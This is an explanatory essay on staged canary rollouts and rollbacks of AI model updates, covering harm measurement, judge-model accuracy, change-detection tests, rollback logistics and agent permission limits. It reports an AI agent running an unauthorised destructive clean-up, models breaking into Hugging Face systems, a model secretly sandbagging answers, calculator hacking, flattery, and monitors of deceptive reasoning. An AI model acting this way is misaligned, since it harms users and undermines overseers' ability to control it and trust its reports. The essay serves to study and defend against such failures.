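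Users also typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, according to *Technological folie à deux*. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

Conversation length is no safer as a measure of success. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions linked to chatbots, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. This is a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may both talk longer and receive more endorsement. Even so, a canary that treated longer conversations as a success could count some of these cases in the new version's favour.

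Ratings can also fail to reflect the effect of a useful safeguard. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. If an update accidentally turned off such a safeguard, ratings would probably stay the same.

Complaints contain more detail, but only about faults that somebody noticed. Developers can turn them into tests. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and tests new models on them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the Sol model repeated the flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Correcting the mistakes that users report may therefore do little to reduce other errors.

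### Tests for any change in the answers

An operator can also test whether a model's answers have changed without judging their quality. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for customers who want to know whether a hosting company is running the model it advertises. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a trusted copy, then calculates

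distance = *S*₁₁ + *S*₂₂ − 2*S*₁₂.

The similarity between two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. *S*₁₁ is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, *S*₂₂ is the average for two answers from the hosted service, and *S*₁₂ is the average for one answer from each. If two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match at nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical models, the expected distance is zero.

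To test whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of change, including quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

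Researchers have since made this kind of monitoring cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months. The researchers compared the probabilities each service reported for a single token and found 37 suspected changes. Some remain unconfirmed because two providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

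Some services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the text of the answers. It finds prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied, so even a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears most often. The paper reports that the method costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method of its kind.

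*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses a sequential test to add up evidence of a change, so an operator can check for one continuously.

A dishonest provider might recognise an outside auditor's test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But even a fair test covers only the prompts in it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to companies that resell access to models, warns that passing does not certify that a provider is serving the right model.

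These tests are most useful to a developer when a change shouldn't affect the model's answers, such as a move to different chips or a new compiler. Such a test might have caught Anthropic's second and third bugs of 2025 without anyone having to judge the quality of the answers.

These tests are much less useful for a new model, because its answers are supposed to be different. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model briefly on 1,000 samples of computer code, then tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the change more than half the time. If a little training on code measurably changes how a model continues an encyclopedia article, almost any model update will fail the test. But a change that made one answer in 10,000 dangerous would barely affect the distance the test measures.

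### How accurate judge models are

A judge model's usefulness depends largely on the share of harmful answers it catches and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Developers often also report precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

OpenAI built a monitor for GPT-5 that read the model's reasoning and looked for signs that it was deceiving the user. On an internal set of test conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive ones, and 81% of its flags were correct. In a set of conversations representative of real use, it flagged 4.8% of answers from o3, an older model, and 2.1% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version. Detecting a difference this large takes only about 700 answers from each model.

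The 81% precision would not hold for a rarer fault. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive and a monitor caught 84% of the deceptive answers, 81% of its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one honest answer in 50,000.

OpenAI also used a judge model with web access to check factual claims, and the judge agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI found that the judge had tended to catch errors the humans missed. This is plausible, because a program can look up dozens of claims without getting tired. Agreement with people is therefore an imperfect measure of a judge's accuracy.

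The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four judge models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when the judge was rerun. Between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts were in unambiguous cases. An operator should therefore use the same judge and instructions to label both versions throughout a canary.

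Judges may also ignore real changes in a policy's meaning. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports tests of 13 models in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean. The judges mostly applied their own standard of safety even when the instructions defined safety differently. If a developer wrote a stricter rule for a children's product, the judge might still apply its usual standard for adults.

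A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. This is a problem for canaries because a model update changes the style of the answers, and developers will usually have checked their judge on the old style. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges that worked well on one model's answers did worse on another's, and in some conditions they were close to guessing. These tests used prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, so judges probably do better on ordinary conversations.

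Judge models can still provide useful warnings. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use on employees' coding tasks. The monitor found more cases than with GPT-5.5 of the model doing something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When employees used the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. OpenAI released the model, saying that such behaviour was still rare and that users should supervise long coding tasks. The agreement between simulation and real use is encouraging, but it does not show that the monitor was accurate, because the monitor could have made the same mistakes in both.

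OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations also predicted an increase in invented facts. The company did not consider this a high risk, because the overall rate was very low and the judge for that category was known to have lower precision. OpenAI had also discounted a similar warning about GPT-5.5. But if a judge is too unreliable to justify stopping a release, a good score from it is weak evidence that the release is safe, and the developer needs a better judge.

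### A harm that doubles from one message in 10,000 to two

Some of the conversations that worry developers most are very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
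| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes indirect signs of suicidal thoughts. City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the 0.07% at roughly 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can greatly change its estimates.

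A rate of one message in 10,000 is also a useful starting point for calculating how long a canary would need to run. Suppose an update raises the rate of some harmful answer from one to two per 10,000 messages. The service handles 10 million messages a day, and the canary and a control each receive 1% of them. The table uses the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates, with a 5% significance level and 80% power.

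| How the operator labels answers | Messages needed in each group | Time needed | Extra harmful answers in the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge | about 235,000 | 2.4 days | about 24 |
| A judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | about 20 million | 200 days | about 2,000 |
| The same judge with a second review that cuts wrong flags to 0.01% | about 455,000 | 4.5 days | about 45 |

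The ordinary judge does badly because it wrongly flags about 100 of every 10,000 messages, while only one or two are harmful. When the harm doubles, total flags rise from 100.9 to 101.8 per 10,000, which is very hard to distinguish from chance. Releasing the update to everybody would cause about 1,000 extra harmful answers a day, and a 200-day canary would do as much harm as two days of full release.

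A second review solves most of this problem, but it takes a lot of work. The first judge would flag about 9,200 messages across the two groups. At a minute each, human review would take more than 150 hours, enough to occupy about four full-time reviewers for the length of the canary. The reviewers would also have to reject 99% of the wrong flags and keep every correct one, which is optimistic to expect. They would also read some of the most private conversations on the service.

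All three results are minimums, because messages from the same user are not independent. If each user sends *m* messages and the labels on any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the operator has to multiply the number of messages by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and even the perfect judge needs almost seven days. Sensitive messages probably do cluster by user. If the 0.07% of users in OpenAI's estimate send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, compared with one in 10,000 overall.

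More data does not help if the judge's error rate differs between the two versions. Suppose the new model is no more harmful than the old one, but its warmer style leads the judge to wrongly flag 1.1% of its answers instead of 1%. This false increase would be about 11 times as large as the increase from a real doubling of harm. After 20 million messages, the test would almost certainly trigger a rollback, even though the update had not increased harm. An operator can check for this by having people label a random sample of flagged answers from both versions without knowing which model wrote them.

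The example's base rate is also too high, because OpenAI's 0.01% counts all messages in which users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a model will answer many of these well. If it answered 10% of them badly, and an update raised this to 20%, bad answers would rise from one to two per 100,000 messages. Detecting that increase would take about 24 days with a perfect judge and more than 50 years with the ordinary judge and no second review.

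It makes more sense to pick out the sensitive messages first and judge only the answers to those. Bad answers would rise from 10% to 20% of that group, and about 240 sensitive messages for each version would be enough to detect the increase, even with the ordinary judge. The canary would receive that many in about 24 days.

However, the selection has to be accurate. As OpenAI points out, if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Likewise, a filter that wrongly selected 1% of ordinary messages would fill the group with harmless conversations. The operator should also select conversations by what the user wrote before the model's first answer, since the model's answers may influence everything the user writes afterwards.

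### Harm that builds up over weeks

Some faults appear only in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when somebody first mentions suicide, yet respond badly after many more messages. A judge that sees only a few messages at a time may miss this decline, and a canary that lasts a few hours will include few of the longest conversations.

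Other effects may appear only after many separate conversations. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites research by Glickman and Sharot, who found that repeated interaction with AI amplified people's biases. A small experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, compared five days of friendly chatbot conversations with keeping a journal. The conversations raised participants' average rating of the technology's empathy from 52 to 68 but did not measurably change their trust in it. These results suggest that some attitudes change over days of use, so measurements from the first hour could be misleading. They do not show that chatbots harm people over time.

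An operator can look for slow effects by keeping a random group of users on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. To detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.084% in the share of weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania, it would need about 620,000 users in each group, assuming it could identify these users correctly. A service with a million users is too small for two groups of that size. City AM's estimate implies that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI could do this with less than 0.1% of them on the old version.

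The comparison would have to last for months, and developers rarely go that long without updating a model. If the developer released another update after six weeks, the operator would have to withhold it from the comparison group too, or it couldn't separate the effects of the two updates. People who stop using the service, possibly because it harmed them, also disappear from its records.

The clearest evidence of harm may come from outside the service. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. Lawsuits can reveal details that chat records don't contain, such as what a person did after closing the app. But they arrive far too late to stop a rollout and can't establish how common a harm is.

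### Harm to people outside the conversation

When a user asks a model about a personal conflict, the other person cannot rate the answer. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the imagined disputes to write a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. If an update had the same effect on real users, the operator's measurements would not include the people who missed out on an apology.

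In the study, sycophantic answers were much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. An operator could instead use a judge model to count how often answers to questions about conflicts do either. A sharp fall in the canary would be a good reason to pause the rollout and read some of the answers, though it would not prove that anyone had suffered, because some questions don't call for discussing the other person.

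This works only if the operator has thought of the people who might be affected and the answer contains some sign of the harm. A judge could flag an answer that helps someone write a false accusation if the conversation reveals that the accusation is false. If the user lies about what happened, the judge has no more information than the model did.

### Harm on which people disagree

OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess more than 1,800 answers to people in serious distress. Two experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If every answer had one correct label and the experts made mistakes independently, each expert would be right about 85% of the time, and an operator could get more accurate labels by taking the majority view of several experts.

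But some disagreements are about values. Suppose a new version advises people to leave their partners in 15% of conversations about unhappy relationships, up from 10%. One reviewer may think the model is finally taking people's unhappiness seriously, while another thinks it is breaking up families. Adding reviewers would make the measurement of the change more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether the change was harmful. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that a single default personality can't suit hundreds of millions of people from every culture.

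A majority vote would hide this kind of disagreement. It would be better to record how different groups of reviewers judge the change, and set a trigger that pauses the rollout when they disagree strongly. A named person can then decide and write down the reason. Using a judge model doesn't avoid the decision, because the model will apply some standard of its own, possibly in spite of its instructions.

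### Prompts aimed at a suspected fault

A developer who already suspects a fault can write prompts that are likely to cause it and try them on both versions before release, instead of waiting for it to appear in live traffic. This is the best way to address the problem shown by the calculation above, because a harm that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary messages may occur once in five answers to the right prompts.

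*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* gives a good example of such a test. The researchers asked the original and warm-trained models the same questions with and without a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. If a model is wrong both times, it probably lacks the information to answer. If it is right without the suggestion but gives the user's wrong answer with it, the suggestion has influenced it. About 140 questions per model would be enough to detect a rise in these sycophantic changes from 5% to 15% of questions.

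Developers can also write prompts to cover situations that are hard to find in their records. For GPT-Live, a voice model, OpenAI wrote prompts on sensitive subjects and converted them to speech. GPT-Live scored 0.84 on the mental health prompts, compared with 0.57 for OpenAI's earlier voice mode.

Such tests usually exaggerate the failure rate, because developers choose difficult prompts. They can also exaggerate an improvement. In October 2025, OpenAI published both results from difficult prompts and estimates from ordinary ChatGPT traffic for the same GPT-5 update. The first column of figures comes from its scores before and after the update.

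| Subject | Fall in failures on difficult prompts | Estimated fall in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% |

Testing with the difficult prompts showed an improvement in all three areas, but overestimated the size of the improvement in two. The prompts are therefore better for finding a fault than for predicting how many users it will affect.

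Simulated conversations can reveal that an update has made one kind of answer better and another worse. In OpenAI's long simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the company's rules in 99.1% of its messages about mental health, slightly more than GPT-5.4. But in conversations about self-harm, it scored only 85.6%, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4 and 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released Sol anyway. The company correctly says these conversations are deliberately difficult and don't represent normal traffic, but a drop this large justifies checking real conversations about self-harm carefully during the rollout.

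Williams and colleagues argue that most tests using targeted prompts cover too few situations and that models can usually recognise them as tests.

Above all, someone has to suspect a fault before anyone can test for it. Before GPT-5.1, few people would have thought to test for calculator hacking. Once OpenAI knew about the behaviour, it could check every later model for it, and it found none in its simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

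## Rolling back a model, and the harm a rollback does not undo

When a model update fails its canary, the operator has to return users to the old model. The operator needs enough computers running the old weights and must decide what happens to conversations already under way with the new model. Even a perfect rollback does not change the answers users have already received.

### Keeping the old version ready

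Rolling back is easiest early in a rollout. When the new version has 5% of the traffic, the old version's servers already handle the other 95%, so a rollback adds only about 5% to their load. When the new version has 90%, the remaining old servers would have to handle ten times their current load. By then the operator needs either spare servers running the old version or time to reload the old weights on servers that are handling user traffic.

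Reloading one copy of a model takes minutes at most. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for around 70 billion and 300 seconds for more than 400 billion.

Loading the weights can be a small part of the time it takes to start a model. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) started a model with seven billion parameters on a server that had never run it. This took 74 seconds, including seven to load the weights and 24 to compile the model for the chip. The researchers cut the startup time for six small models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds by sharing compiled code and other results between servers and starting some programs in advance. An operator should therefore keep the old version's compiled files as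 well as its weights.

A large service takes much longer to roll back because it can't take all its servers offline at once. If it reloads 2% of them at a time and each batch takes five minutes, the rollback takes just over four hours, even without pauses to check for errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 took about 24 hours.

Storing an old model's weights is cheap. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping the model in service is expensive and uses computers that developers want for newer models. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes OpenAI as saying it will generally retire models two generations back to free up computing power. If a harm were discovered after the older model had been retired, OpenAI would have to start running that model again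 to roll back.

### Switches, prompt patches and weight swaps

Some ways of undoing a change are much faster than replacing the weights. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to the newsletter *Grounded*, by 9:59 pm requests to either model returned an error directing customers to Opus 4.8, which was still running.

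| Method | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Google disables a faulty quota check, June 2025 | Within 40 minutes, including the time to find the cause |
| System prompt patch | OpenAI makes GPT-4o less flattering, April 2025 | The same night, before the full rollback began |
| Withdrawal in favour of a model already running | Anthropic disables Fable 5, June 2026 | At most 4 hours 38 minutes after the order |
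| Full weight swap | OpenAI restores the earlier GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 24 hours |

These times are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic's includes the time it spent deciding how to obey the order, and OpenAI gives no exact time for its prompt patch. A switch can act much faster than Google's did. Cloudflare, for example, has a system that applies changes across its whole network within seconds.

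A developer can also put the choice of model behind a feature flag. If both versions are running with enough capacity, moving everyone back to the old one is then almost as quick as turning off a button in an app. Whether a rollback takes seconds or a day therefore depends largely on how much hardware the developer is willing to keep in reserve.

A prompt patch is quick because engineers don't have to reload anything. But it only changes the model's instructions and leaves its weights as they were, and it may have side effects, as Anthropic's length limits did. It also doesn't reach businesses that use the model through the API with their own system prompts. A patch makes sense as a stopgap for flattery, but it would be a poor remedy for a model that sometimes ignores instructions, because the model might ignore the patch too.

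The old version may also have faults that the new one fixed. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) describes a 29 October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users. OpenAI meant the update to make answers shorter and less flattering, but the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. Its length-adjusted score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. Rolling back to the 7 October version would probably reduce the errors and bring back the flattery. Going back further, to the August model, would make the errors worse than in either October version.

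### Conversations, memories and customers' prompts

After a rollback, the old model has to continue conversations that the new one began, and these may contain flattery or bad advice. The operator could make everyone start new conversations, but people would lose work in progress. A less disruptive option is to instruct the old model, within the affected conversations, to reassess the earlier advice. Engineers could test this on saved conversations before a rollback.

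Saved memories can last much longer than a conversation. If the service labels each memory with the model version that wrote it, the operator can find the suspect ones after a rollback. Deleting them all would be simple, but some will be correct and important, such as a memory that the user is allergic to penicillin. Asking users to review them is slower but safer.

Business customers have a different problem, because they tune their prompts to a particular version. Suppose a travel company deletes the warnings against inventing flight times from its prompt because the new model doesn't need them. If the developer then rolls back, the old model will run without the warnings that kept it accurate. Developers should tell customers when a new version is still in its bake time, so that customers keep their old prompts, and notify them as soon as a rollback starts.

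When OpenAI replaces a model in ChatGPT, some organisations whose workflows rely on the old one can keep it for a limited period (OpenAI, *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). API customers can't always go back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI never released a fixed, dated version of the 2025 GPT-4o model. OpenAI had offered it under the undated name chatgpt-4o-latest, which it removed on 17 February 2026. The most recent fixed version was from November 2024, so a business that had built its product on the 2025 model had no exact copy to return to.

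### When the replacement causes the harm

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users at the same time. Some people complained that they had received no warning and that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's tone. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) reports that Sam Altman promised on 8 August to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced its return on 12 August.

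The newsletter *GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT* reports that Altman admitted it had been "a mistake" to remove older models so abruptly. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the #Keep4o protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for practical work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One creative professional called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% said nothing else was an adequate substitute.

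Neither study shows how many people the removal hurt. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's 61,846 posts from 6,270, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, and both researchers collected them from a protest. But OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 could easily have missed this harm, because a small group that suffers badly may hardly affect the average in an A/B test. If participants can still switch back to the old model, the test also doesn't show how losing it would affect them.

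An operator can launch a new model first and remove its predecessor later. OpenAI could have made GPT-5 the default, kept GPT-4o as an option and watched who continued to choose it. It could then have asked those users what they needed before setting a date to remove GPT-4o. Lai cites earlier research suggesting that people adapt better to changes they can opt into.

People's attachment to a model may also be a reason to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest may have been grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost abilities, and cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety concern. This may be right about some users, but withdrawing a model that encourages dependence leaves dependent people behind, so the withdrawal needs more care when the attachment is more harmful.

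OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February. It said newer models now had better personalities and more customisation options, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a service with 800 million users, 0.1% is 800,000 people. If OpenAI counted free users, who hadn't been given the choice, the share among those with access was higher. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, businesses and universities could use GPT-4o for another seven weeks in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. Existing conversations moved to newer models by default.

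Restoring a model doesn't necessarily restore the service people had. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after 19 days, with a new classifier that blocked sensitive requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 in tests by BridgeMind, a benchmarking group. BridgeMind blamed the safeguards for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody had independently verified these results, but Anthropic had warned that the classifier might flag some legitimate coding work.

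### Harm that remains after a rollback

A rollback works best when the damage is confined to the service. Once someone has acted on a model's answer, or the model has acted for them, restoring the old version does not undo the consequences.

| What the new version did | After the rollback | What may still help |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer that nobody has used | The user can ask again | A notice beside the old answer |
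| Saved a misleading note about the user | The note stays | Review or deletion |
| Wrote faulty code that a team merged into its product | The code stays, and other code may depend on it | A list of every change the version made |
| Persuaded somebody to stop a medicine | The person may still be untreated | A direct warning and medical help |
| Sent a private document to a stranger | The stranger still has it | A request to delete it |
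| Became available as published weights | Anyone with a copy can run it | A warning to people who use it |

The medicine example comes from a Reddit post, described by Infobae, in which a user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine around the time of the flattering GPT-4o update. Whether or not this account is accurate, rolling back the model would not have sent that person any advice to see a doctor. Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its driving software within a day, but it also had to notify the owners of affected cars. For severe faults, AI developers could similarly find the affected conversations and warn those users. The warnings would have to be selective, because an inaccurate judge model might alarm thousands of people whose answers were fine.

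The most useful preparation for merged code is a record of which model version wrote each change. A team could then review a few hundred changes instead of its whole program. Without it, the team may not be able to tell which code came from the canary, especially if engineers edited that code afterwards.

Published weights can't go through a percentage rollout in the usual sense. The developer may offer them to 1% of its customers first, but one customer can release them to everyone by posting a copy online. Any staged rollout has to happen while the developer still runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

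### Why 1% of traffic can have much larger effects

Sending less traffic to a canary makes its harmful mistakes less frequent, but not less severe. Suppose an agent would carry out a million tasks a day at full release, and once in 100,000 tasks it emails a company's customer database to the wrong address. Full release would cause about ten leaks a day, while a 1% canary would cause one every ten days on average. Each leak would still expose just as many people, and a ten-day canary would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

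A model can harm people who are outside the canary group or don't use the service. One agent can change a code library that thousands of other programs use, or send a false accusation to somebody's employer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, when they were serving no customer traffic.

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users have been able to share scheduled tasks since August 2026, and each recipient can schedule an independent copy. If a canary model helped to write a faulty task, copies could run in accounts that never received the new version, and a rollback wouldn't necessarily remove them. An operator withdrawing an agent therefore has to replace the weights, stop the agent's unfinished work, check its scheduled tasks and cancel any access to outside systems that it no longer needs.

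### Limiting permissions as well as traffic

For an agent, the operator needs to expand in stages both what the new version may do and how many people have it. It could first let 1% of users' agents read files and draft messages, but not send anything, then raise the share to 10% and 50%. When it allows the agents to send messages, it should start again at 1%, because nobody has tested whether the new version sends messages to the right people, even though half the users may have tried it by then.

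An agent whose permissions require it to ask for approval before every action is slow, and people may start to approve requests without reading them. It makes sense to require approval mainly for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Approval requests also let the operator track how often users refuse an agent's actions, before any damage occurs. If users normally refuse 2% of requests, the operator would need about 3,800 requests from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A sharp rise would be a good reason to stop the rollout, but a steady rate could just mean that users had stopped paying attention.

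The limit has to be in the software that carries out the action, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. According to Pearl, the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes tried to use external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. If the email program refuses to send anything without the user's confirmation, the model can prepare a bad message but can't send it.

OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it withheld the model's advanced hacking abilities from most customers. ChatGPT also pauses some actions until the user has reviewed them. Plus and Pro users can create tasks that start when an email arrives, while users on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan can't. This email limit depends on what people pay, so it probably has as much to do with cost as with safety, and it doesn't change as a new model proves reliable.

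Anthropic's rollout of its Mythos models was closer to a staged release of abilities. *Grounded* reports that from April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos only to organisations that manage critical infrastructure. In June, Anthropic released the same underlying system to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers that passed requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to Opus 4.8. These limits apply to what the model will help with and are separate from the permissions that determine which files, accounts and outside systems it can change.

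Anthropic also hid one of Fable's limits. When the model detected certain work on developing other AI models, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. Developers found out within hours, and Anthropic apologised and promised to make such limits visible. Hidden limits are a particular problem for a business running its own canary, because its engineers would see worse results and could not tell a deliberate restriction from a fault.

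Neither company appears to have published a schedule for widening an agent's permissions as evidence about a new version accumulates. Until developers do, customers can set some limits themselves, for example by giving a new version a read-only database account.
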